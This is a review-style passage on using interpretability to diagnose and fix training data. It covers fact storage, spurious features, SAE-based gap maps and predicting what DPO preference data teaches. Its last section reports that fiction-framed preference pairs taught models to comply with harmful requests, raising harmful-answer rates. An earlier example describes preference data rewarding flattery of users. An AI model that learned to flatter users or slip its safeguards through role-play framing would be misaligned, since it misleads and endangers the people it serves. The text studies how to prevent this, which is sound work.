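A fact can also be present in the training data, and in the network, in a form that the network can't use. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of all these people, fine-tuned the models on questions about half the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

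A model trained on one biography per person reproduced the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. When trained on five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6% correctly. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still got almost every answer wrong after training on the single biographies 1,350 times.

To find where the models had stored the facts, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes to predict each fact from the activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until just before the text named the employer. The activations on the person's name did not contain the employer, so the model had apparently tied it to the facts before it. After training on varied biographies, the probe could predict all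 six facts almost perfectly before the first one appeared.

A second probe was given only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked how many questions the model could answer after fine-tuning. Birth date also fits the pattern. It always came right after the name in the single biographies, and the model answered 33% of the questions about it, far more than for the other facts.

Measuring feature coverage would not have revealed this problem, because the training data already contained every fact but presented the facts with too little variety. Rewording the biographies five times without reordering their sentences raised accuracy only to 41%, while putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%.

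Allen-Zhu and Li first showed that varied text works and then used the probes to find out why, so the probes didn't suggest the remedy. A developer could still use the name-only probe before fine-tuning to check whether fine-tuning on questions is likely to work. But the probe doesn't show which remedy to choose. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training also worked, raising accuracy on the other half to 86.6% with only one biography per person.

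A developer may not need to rewrite every rare fact, either. The researchers added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people and fine-tuned the model on questions about these new people. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding general text instead did not have this effect, so the varied text has to resemble the text that the model struggles with.

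### Varied training and readable features

Narrow training data can also make a network's features harder to read. The 2020 article *Understanding RL Vision* studies agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so the researchers could train agents on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. Two researchers rated whether the features in each agent made sense, for example by responding consistently to one kind of obstacle. The table averages the results over two agents for each number of levels.

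| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels. The agent trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorised how long each level lasted, and its features detected irrelevant background objects. This led the researchers to propose the diversity hypothesis, which states that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training data varies enough at the matching level of abstraction. In CoinRun, the arrangement of objects varies but the artwork doesn't, and the interpretable features were the ones that detected objects.

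*Understanding RL Vision* describes the hypothesis as "highly unproven". The interpretability ratings were subjective, and for one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher's rating was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. The link between interpretability and performance is also weak. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, agents became better at new levels, but their features became no easier to interpret.

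If the hypothesis is right, unreadable features could be a sign that the training data is too narrow. In CoinRun, though, testing the agents on new levels already showed this more easily and precisely. The researchers also tried making the data more varied. They retrained an agent with randomly generated artwork to get clearer images of what the features responded to, but the images did not improve. They suspect that extra variety helps only if the task requires the network to deal with it, and CoinRun requires little visual skill.

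### Starting from a model's mistakes

Feature coverage ignores whether the model actually does badly on a feature. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, start from the model's results instead. They run a model on a set of benchmarks, record how strongly each SAE feature (they call them concepts) is active on each question, and calculate a score for every concept $c$:

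$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's mark on question $i$, and $s_{c,i}$ is the concept's average activation over the question's tokens. Suppose a palindrome concept has activations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 on three questions, and the model gets only the last two right. The score is only (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.3 + 0.1), or 0.33, because the model failed on the question where the concept was most active. The researchers average these scores over all the benchmarks.

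Weak concepts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten benchmarks included palindromes, cooking times, the addition sign and politely declining requests. Some of these match weaknesses other researchers had reported. The scores were stable when Bohacek and colleagues repeatedly left out a random fifth of the questions. An SAE from a different model gave similar themes, though not the same individual concepts.

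The map also shows that the ten benchmarks never activated 314 of the concepts, including some about explaining the assistant's limitations. A developer who relied on these benchmarks would not notice a weakness in those areas.

A low score only suggests a gap, however. Bohacek and colleagues point out that a concept may score badly simply because it appears in hard questions. The low score for politely declining is also difficult to interpret, because the benchmarks test facts, mathematics, reasoning and bias rather than refusals. It means that the model did badly on questions where the concept was active, which may have little to do with how well it declines requests. The map also can't show concepts that the model doesn't represent at all.

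They suggest using the gaps to choose benchmarks and write new questions, but they did not retrain a model on its weak concepts. A promising experiment would be to find concepts that are both weak in this sense and missing from the training data, write examples for them, and use equally weak concepts that the data covers well as a control.

A developer can also find weak spots by comparing two models, without looking inside either of them. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) trained an SAE on descriptions of words in context, combined with the probabilities that two language models gave each word. The resulting features pick out contexts in which one model predicts much better than the other. For example, 13-billion-parameter models predicted archaic spelling and dialect better than 7-billion-parameter ones. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that smaller models lose rare features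 first, but it doesn't show whether adding archaic text to the training data would close the gap.

### Tracing a mechanism to its training examples

The methods above look for examples that would fill a gap. Another approach is to find the existing examples that build a useful mechanism and add more like them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) applied this approach to induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "B" next.

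They estimated the influence of each training example $z$ with

$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f,$$

where $L(z)$ is the loss on the example, $f$ measures how well the head does its job, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. All the derivatives are with respect to the head's own weights. The result estimates how much $f$ would change if the example counted slightly more in training.

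The researchers then retrained language models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Removing the most influential examples, which made up at most 10% of the data in the period when the heads form, slowed the heads' development. Duplicating those examples sped it up, while removing or duplicating random examples made almost no difference. Many influential examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and even meaningless strings of repeated characters.

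Chen and colleagues also asked a language model to describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential examples and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this text to the training data raised the measure of induction-head strength by 10% to 16% at the end of the training period they studied. Examples chosen with the smallest model also worked in the larger ones, which would reduce the computation needed for the search.

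However, the practical benefit looks small. The induction heads eventually reached about the same strength whether the researchers removed the influential examples or duplicated them, so the examples affected when the heads formed rather than whether they did. The generated text neither harmed nor noticeably improved general language modelling or recall of facts. Someone who knew what induction heads do could also have guessed that repetitive text would help them form.

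For less familiar mechanisms, a list of influential examples may not make clear what to add. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) addresses this for refusals by fitting a simple formula that predicts a model's tendency to refuse from a few SAE features, then estimating how each fine-tuning example shifts that formula. A developer can then see which features an influential example strengthens or weakens in the refusal decision.

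## Repairing a network that relies on the wrong feature

Even a training set that covers every feature a task needs can lead a network to rely on an irrelevant feature that happens to occur with the right answer. If most of the sofas in the training photographs stand on carpet, a network can score well by recognising carpet, but it will then fail on a sofa on tiles. Carpet is then a spurious feature, one that occurs with the right answer in the training data but not in use. A developer who finds that a network depends on such a feature can penalise the dependence, retrain part of the network, enlarge the network, collect more data or remove the feature from the activations. Some of these remedies have brought large gains, but others have made the network worse.

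### Birds and backgrounds

Much of the research uses Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background usually matches the bird.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Average accuracy hides this. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, therefore divide the examples into groups by label and background, and report the error in the worst one:

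$$\text{worst-group error} = \max_{g}\, P(\hat{y} \neq y \mid g)$$

Here $g$ is a group such as "waterbird on land", $y$ is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction. Worst-group accuracy is 1 minus this error. The background-only classifier has an average accuracy of 95% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Real networks usually fall somewhere between. A ResNet that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained in the ordinary way scored 98.1% on average and 74.9% on its worst group. (Their paper lists the same four group sizes with the two kinds of bird swapped, but the smallest group is waterbirds on land, as Sagawa and colleagues have it.)

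### Penalising the explanation

An early remedy put the explanation itself into the training objective. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, minimised

$$\sum_i -\log f_\theta(x_i)_{y_i} \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - e_{i,S} \big\rVert_1 .$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on the labels. In the second, $\beta(x_{i,S})$ is the attribution for part $S$ of input $i$, and $e_{i,S}$ is the value the developer thinks it should have, which is zero for a spurious feature. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. A method called contextual decomposition computes $\beta$ by splitting each layer's output into what came from $S$ and everything else. This takes one pass through the network, whereas penalising gradient-based attributions means computing gradients of gradients.

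Rieger and colleagues tried this method on photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did, so an ordinary network used the patches as a sign that a lesion was harmless. The researchers located the patches by colour and set the patches' target contribution to zero. The table gives results on test photographs without patches. AUC is the chance that the network ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one, and F1 falls as missed cancers or false alarms increase.

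| Training | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Penalty on gradients (an earlier method) | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Leaving out the photographs with patches produced at least half of the gain. This also acts on the finding that the network relies on the patches, but it needs no new loss. The penalty's remaining advantage, 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1, is less than twice the largest spread between runs that the paper allows for.

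The penalty helped more when the researchers added the spurious feature themselves. In film reviews where one added word marked the positive examples and another marked the negative ones, it raised accuracy on unmarked reviews from 56.6% to 75.4%. On handwritten digits that each had one colour in training and a different colour in the test, it raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%. Guessing would give 10%, and two penalties based on gradients did no better than that. But Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to grey would solve this task.

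Another of their experiments suggests that a feature shouldn't be removed just because it looks illegitimate. A network predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not, it recommended jail at a rate of 0.47 for black defendants and 0.22 for white ones. Hiding race from the network barely changed these rates (0.44 and 0.23). Training it to give race *more* importance lowered both, to 0.39 and 0.20. Their explanation is that other variables, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups, so the network needs race to interpret them.

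### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues asked whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the bird. They tested networks on the usual Waterbirds images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
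| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

With the background removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one that had never seen a bird on the wrong background. The bird features were present, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. Some of those features may have come from the networks' earlier training on ImageNet. But the results were much the same for networks trained from scratch on images that joined an easy picture to a harder one. The exception was a dataset that paired digits with photographs of cars and trucks, where the digit always indicated the correct answer. The network trained on it had not learned the harder feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

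If a network's features are sound, the whole network doesn't need to be replaced. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer, training the new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group. They call this deep feature reweighting. The table compares it with Group DRO, which trains the whole network while continually raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

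| Task and spurious feature | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 74.9 (98.1) | 92.9 (94.2) | 91.4 (93.5) |
| Blond hair in celebrity photographs: gender | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.3 (91.3) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another: negation words | 65.9 (82.8) | 74.7 (82.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| Toxic comments: mentions of religion, race or gender | 55.6 (92.1) | 70.1 (87.2) | 69.9 (88.9) |

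Group DRO could change every feature in the network and had group labels for all the training data, but it did clearly better than the new last layer only on the sentence task. On the other three tasks, the features learned in ordinary training were therefore about as useful as any that Group DRO found. The diagnosis also predicted the size of the gain. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7% in the grey-background test, where the background could not interfere, and 92.9% with the new last layer.

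Learning to read a feature is an unusually direct way to repair the network here, because the two are nearly the same operation. A linear probe for "waterbird", trained on balanced data, is itself a new last layer, so if the probe works on every group, the repaired network will too.

Retraining the last layer lowers average accuracy on data that resemble the training set, by 4 to 5 points on three of the tasks, because the background does help there. The method also needs balanced examples that the network has not been trained on; reusing training images works less well. It can only change how much the network relies on features it already has. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures stripped of their normal texture, which raised the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a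 whole network on those pictures gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, the method can help the worst group but the repaired network is still susceptible to spurious features.

### A larger network

Sagawa and colleagues found that widening a network can increase its error on rare groups, even though narrow networks drop rare features. They trained networks of increasing width to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men make up about 1% of the training set, and weighted the loss so that every group counted equally. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. In networks wide enough to fit every training photograph, worst-group error rose above 60%, although average error fell.

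They attribute this to memorisation. A large network can fit any example by using accidental details that occur in no other example. It can therefore reach zero training error either by using the spurious feature and memorising the exceptions, or by using the right feature and memorising the examples where that feature is unclear. Training tends to find the solution with smaller weights, which is roughly the one that requires less memorisation.

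Their synthetic data contain 3,000 examples, and the spurious feature points to the wrong answer in 300 of them. The right feature is noisy, and at the noise level they chose, the best possible guess from it is wrong about 16% of the time, or on about 480 examples. A model that relies on the spurious feature therefore has fewer exceptions to memorise, but it fails on new examples from the minority. If the groups were equal in size, the spurious feature would be wrong on 1,500 examples, and relying on the right feature would require less memorising. In their simulations with equal groups, larger models did have a lower worst-group error.

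For a simplified linear model they proved bounds with the same shape:

$$\lVert w_{\text{spurious}} \rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{right}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}$$

The left side of each is the squared size of the weights in a solution that uses only that feature. $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ is the total number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the accidental details, and the $\gamma$s are constants. When the minority is small enough, the spurious solution has the smaller weights. Weighting the minority more heavily does not change this, because the weighting does not affect the linear model's final solution once the model can fit every example.

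Sagawa and colleagues discarded celebrity photographs until every group was the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the data. A wide network trained on these photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1%, lower than that of the narrow network trained on the full dataset. The average errors were about the same, at 11.1% for the wide network and 11.3% for the narrow one.

Later results seemed to contradict this. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several kinds of network and never found that a larger one did worse on its worst group. Among networks pretrained on ImageNet, going from 18 layers to 152 lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds by about 18%, while networks trained from scratch merely did no worse as they grew.

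However, the two studies trained for different objectives. Pham and colleagues used ordinary training, which gives small groups no extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that without this weighting, the worst group does badly at every network size. The harm they report is that larger networks lose the benefit weighting brings to small networks, and ordinary training doesn't provide that benefit in the first place. Pretraining also matters, since the clear improvements with size came from pretrained networks.

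LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* that the effect of network size also depends on class balancing, which doesn't require knowing the spurious feature. They fine-tuned pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and balanced classes such as landbirds and waterbirds. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks generally did better on the worst group, by up to 12 points among those able to fit every training example. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, using a larger network made no difference or made performance on that group worse.

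The suitable method depends on whether the small group belongs to the larger or the smaller class. Cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds also cuts the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls. In the celebrity photographs, the small group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so the same cut removes none of them. Showing the smaller class more often discards nothing, but over a long training run the network sees the same few blond men repeatedly, and accuracy on that group collapses.

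Even where using a larger model helps, it may not correct the fault. *AGRO* (2022) reports that, on the sentence task, larger and better pretrained models had higher average and worst-group accuracy, but the gap between the two accuracies did not change. These models were better at the task in general, but there is no sign that they relied less on negation words.

### More data, and which data

Collecting more training images can lower a network's accuracy on the group it classifies worst. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of adding data in *When More is Less*, using chest X-rays from four hospital datasets and nine diagnostic labels. They trained a network on one hospital's images, then on those plus a second hospital's, and tested both versions on images from both hospitals. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), the additional data lowered worst-group accuracy, even though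 the test included images from the second hospital.

The cause is that hospitals differ in how common a disease is. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the images from one of the four hospitals and 1.31% of those from another. With 10,000 images from each, the first hospital supplies 682 cases and the second 131, so 84% of the cases come from the first. Recognising the hospital therefore helps predict the disease, which it could not do when all the images came from a single hospital.

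Linear probes on the networks' activations identified almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, compared with 70% to 80% accuracy for the disease the networks had been trained to detect. Even a patch of 8 × 8 pixels from the centre of an X-ray was enough to tell two of the datasets from the other two 99.6% of the time.

To test whether the networks used the hospital an image came from, Compton and colleagues checked which patients the networks did better and worse on. A network that uses the hospital should improve on sick patients from the hospital where disease was more common and on healthy patients from the other, and get worse on the rest. That pattern appeared in 37 of the 47 harmful cases. When they repeated the comparison with the total number of images held constant, including images from the second hospital did harm 51% of the time, so part of the benefit in the successful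 cases had come from having more images.

The natural correction is to make the disease equally common in both hospitals' data by discarding healthy images from the hospital where it is rarer. In the pneumonia example, this would mean discarding about 8,100 of the second hospital's 9,869 healthy images. Balancing improved on the unbalanced mixture in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but it beat training on one hospital alone in only 33. It worsened performance in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital had already been helping, probably because of the lost images. Balancing was most useful when the disease was much more common at one hospital than at the other, a difference that a developer can calculate from the labels before training.

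Data help most directly when they contradict the spurious feature. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment with small photographs in which a network had learned to treat a meaningless marker as a cue for "automobile". Adding the marker to 9,000 test images of other things changed the network's answer 33.5% of the time. After further training on relevant counterexamples, this fell to about 10.1%, and accuracy on automobiles rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The repair was incomplete, because a paired network trained on clean data changed its answer only 1.2% of the time.

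### Removing the feature from the activations

If a feature has a direction, a developer can delete that direction and leave the data alone. Let $v$ be the direction of the spurious feature, with length 1, and $z$ the average activation vector of examples without it. The network then replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - v\,(v \cdot h) + v\,(v \cdot z),$$

so every example looks equally free of the feature. Concept ablation during fine-tuning keeps this step in place while the later layers train, which stops them from learning to use the direction. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain two precautions. The layers before the deletion must stay frozen, or they may learn to pass on the same information in another direction. And the examples used to find $v$ should all belong to one class.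 If they do not, $v$ will point partly towards whatever distinguishes the classes, and the deletion will remove that too.

The same danger arises whenever the spurious direction overlaps with one the task needs, and superposition makes such overlap normal. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested this type of repair on UrbanCars, a set of images with misleading backgrounds and objects. A linear classifier on a frozen network's features had a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. The paper applied three methods that remove a bias from the features after a language model has specified what the bias is. They lowered worst-group accuracy to between 3.2% and 11.3%, and overall accuracy fell as well.

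The opposite approach is to add the spurious feature to every example, so that it no longer distinguishes them, and retrain. According to *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), this made networks depend less on planted patterns but lowered accuracy on images both with and without them. Ordinary fine-tuning barely helped. The paper's method, which edits weights in layers chosen by attribution, led to similar accuracy on both kinds of image.

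In language models, an SAE can supply the directions. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies an automated version of a method called SHIFT to a biased classifier of people's professions:

1. Train a probe to predict the spurious signal from the SAE's features.
2. Select the features that contribute most to the probe's answer.
3. Set those features to zero and train a new classifier on what remains.
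4. Test it on examples in which the spurious signal does not go with the profession.

This finds features that carry the signal, whether or not the old classifier used them. That is reasonable here, because the new classifier could otherwise use any that remained. But the developer may lose more useful information with each feature deleted.

*FiLoRA* (2026) regulates a model's reliance on chosen features during fine-tuning instead of deleting them. When the researchers removed spurious features from the inputs, the answers of models trained with FiLoRA changed much less than those of models adapted by full fine-tuning, LoRA or prompting. This stability is only indirect evidence of a repair, since a model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable. A second test provides stronger evidence. As the researchers increasingly suppressed the spurious features, performance declined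 more gradually with FiLoRA than with the alternatives.

### The remedies side by side

Most of these results come from studies that each tested a favoured remedy on its own terms. Delzer and Bender applied five remedies to the same networks, trained on nine biased image sets. These included faces with a watermark that went with smiling, tissue slides whose colour revealed the hospital, and ovarian follicles whose size went with their stage of growth. Besides retraining the last layer, Group DRO and deleting the feature's direction, they tested a descendant of the explanation penalty. It adds

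$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_h f \cdot v\big)^2$$

to the loss, which penalises the output $f$ for changing when the activations move along the spurious direction.

The remaining remedy is to create counterexamples. A generative model alters each training image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If a face still isn't smiling but now has a bolder watermark, the developer adds the altered image to the training set under its original label. The developer then retrains the last layer.

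The table averages worst-group accuracy over all nine sets, with known group labels for the methods that need them, and shows the follicles separately.

| Remedy | Average of nine sets | Follicles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 48.1% |
| Last layer retrained on a balanced subset | 35.8% | 70.8% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% | 66.7% |
| Spurious direction deleted | 47.9% | 66.7% |
| Sensitivity to the direction penalised | 60.5% | 66.7% |
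| Last layer retrained with manufactured counterexamples | 63.4% | 66.7% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally do better, but the amount of balanced data may explain much of the ranking. In eight of the nine datasets, each minority group had only 8 training images, so the balanced subset used to retrain the last layer contained 32 images, which the network had already fitted. In the follicle dataset, the smallest group had 93 training images, and plain retraining of the last layer ranked first.

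The remedies with the best and worst average results both retrain only the last layer, but they differ in their supply of counterexamples. This suggests that these networks, too, often had the right features but lacked the data to weight them properly. The comparison is not quite even, because the teacher standing in for a human expert was a network trained on unbiased data. No remedy was reliable everywhere. On one of the tissue sets, the manufactured counterexamples lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Choosing good settings was also partly luck, because there were only two validation images per minority group.

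All five remedies started from a fault that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Finding an unknown fault is a separate problem, and the network may not use a feature just because it correlates with the label in the data. In a standard collection of sentence pairs, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times higher when "never" appears, but that alone doesn't show that a network trained on the pairs relies on the word. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) therefore test whether the network uses a pattern before they repair anything. They have a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and they count the pattern as used only if the network becomes less likely to give the associated answer.

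A language model called BERT used nine of the ten suspect patterns in the sentence pairs, and its successor RoBERTa used six, although both had learned from the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer on examples balanced for the confirmed patterns. Accuracy on HANS, a test in which shared words are misleading, rose by up to 12.6 points. On toxic comments, their automatic groups matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that Kirichenko and colleagues had achieved with hand-labelled groups.

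In film reviews, the network used none of the suspect patterns, and retraining on groups built from them did not help. This is consistent with the repair working by correcting a real dependence, but it may also be that a network without a shortcut has little to gain from any repair. A better test would retrain RoBERTa on groups built from patterns it does not use and compare the result with retraining on groups built from the six it does.

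## Predicting from a dataset's features what training will change

The repairs in the previous section began with a network that had already learned to rely on the wrong feature. Finding the fault in the training data first would be cheaper, because the developer could change the data or the objective before paying for the training run. Feature coverage helps by listing what a dataset lacks. Predicting which features the dataset's contents will strengthen or weaken in the model is harder.

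Researchers have tried this on preference data, which developers use late in the training of a language model. By then the model has learned from web text and from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model $\pi_\theta$ to favour the preferred answer more than the SFT model $\pi_0$ did, by minimising

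$$L = -\log \sigma(\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = g(y^+) - g(y^-), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} .$$

The quantity $g(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer $y$ more likely and negative if training has made $y$ less likely. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the SFT model. The data record which answer was preferred but not why, so if the preferred answers are more accurate and also contain more emojis, the model may learn both traits.

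### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for such differences in Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs made for the OLMo models. They trained an SAE with 65,000 features on an SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B. A single behaviour is often spread over many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts. This produced 814 groups, or concepts. They then made their predictions in four steps:

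1. Run both answers of every pair through the model and record which features are active on more than 1% of each answer's tokens.
2. For each concept, count the features active only in the preferred answer, subtract those active only in the rejected one, and divide by the number of features in the concept.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics, according to which concepts appear in either answer.
4. Compare each concept's average score inside a topic with its average elsewhere, and keep the difference if it has the same sign in both halves of the data.

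Suppose a refusal concept has ten features. In one pair, one of them is active only in the preferred answer and four only in the rejected answer, so the score is (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3. If the score averages −0.3 for stories about crime and 0 elsewhere, the preferred answers tend to show less refusal than the rejected ones in those stories, and the prediction is that DPO will make the model refuse less in them.

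The third step doesn't use information about which answer was preferred. If it did, the difference would be built into the topics, and the fourth step would prove nothing. Comparing each topic with the rest of the dataset also removes effects that are common to the whole dataset. For example, longer answers activate more features of every kind, so if the preferred answers are usually longer, almost every concept would seem to be preferred without this comparison.

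A second version of the method first groups the prompts by their features, then compares the preferred and rejected answers within each group. This can reveal a pattern specific to one kind of prompt, such as a preference for added links when somebody asks for help with a sensitive subject, that would disappear in an average over the whole dataset.

### How well the predictions held

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO. They sampled its answers to Dolci prompts before and after training, and used the SAE to measure how much each concept had changed. The first version of the method had an $R^2$ of 0.9, meaning its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the measured changes. The version that starts from prompts had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model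 noticeably.

Both figures come from one model and one dataset. The test prompts came from the training data, so the result doesn't show that the predictions hold for new kinds of prompt. The same SAE produced the predictions and the measurements, so a mislabeled feature would still count as a success if it moved in the expected direction. Bhalla and colleagues do not report how many of the 814 concepts they compared, and a few concepts that changed a lot could account for most of a high $R^2$. The paper also gives the SAE's layer as 24 in one place and 20 in another, so anyone repeating the test would have to work out which is correct.

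The most important omission is a comparison with other ways of predicting the changes. DPO trains a model towards the preferred answers, so most properties that distinguish them from the rejected ones should become more common. Counts of words and formatting marks might also predict the changes well, as might a language model that reads a sample of the pairs and lists the differences.

*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's post on its own research, argues that a language model would have to guess what training will teach, whereas an SAE lets researchers measure it directly. This is plausible, but the post doesn't compare the two. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in this claim, because it is building the method into Silico, its platform for people who train models.

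### Four ways to change what training rewards

Once a developer knows that the data will teach something unwanted, there are several ways to prevent it. Bhalla and colleagues derive them from a standard result about training with a reward $r$ and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. The best possible model is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

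They treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, some of which nobody meant to reward. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly an answer expresses an unwanted concept, reward shaping subtracts it:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Suppose the SFT model is equally likely to give two equally good answers, one that flatters the user ($s = 1$) and one that doesn't ($s = 0$). If the data in effect add a reward of 0.7 for flattery and $\beta$ is 1, training makes the flattering answer $e^{0.7}$, or about 2, times as likely as the other. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 makes them equally likely again, and setting it to 1.4 makes the flattering answer half as likely as the other. Reward shaping can therefore reduce a trait below its original level or, with the opposite sign, strengthen a trait the developer wants.

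DPO has no explicit reward, so the correction goes inside the loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. If the preferred answer is much more flattering than the rejected one, the added term already accounts for the preference, and the pair changes the model less. For example, when the added term is 2, the pair's weight in the first update falls from 0.50 to 0.12.

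The other three remedies have the same aim:

- Filtering removes the pairs, or only the words, in which the unwanted concept explains the preference.
- Prompting during training adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as using plenty of emojis. The model can then attribute the emojis to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so the weights do not have to change to produce it. Concept ablation, from the previous section, deletes the direction instead.

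Treating the reward as a sum assumes that the concepts are independent, and often they are not. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time (bold type, emojis, tables, horizontal lines or em dashes). Most of their methods also reduced habits they did not target. Filtering and reward shaping based on SAE features were more selective but reduced the targeted habit less. This is probably because the SAE splits "bold type" into several narrower features, and the methods acted on only some of them.

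### Weakened safeguards

One prediction was that training on Dolci would teach the model to comply with unsafe requests. Some of the preference pairs behind this prediction present a harmful request as fiction. In one, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI that has to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected answer refuses.

DPO did increase harmful answers in all four models that Bhalla and colleagues tested. Three of the models learned from Dolci, and the largest learned from a similar dataset, Tulu 3. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on a set of safety tests and, in brackets, the percentage of harmless requests that the model answered.

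| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | DPO, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 (88.8) | 21.7 (98.8) | 15.6 (96.0) | 4.0 (84.4) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 (89.6) | 13.2 (98.0) | 5.8 (93.2) | 1.4 (80.4) |
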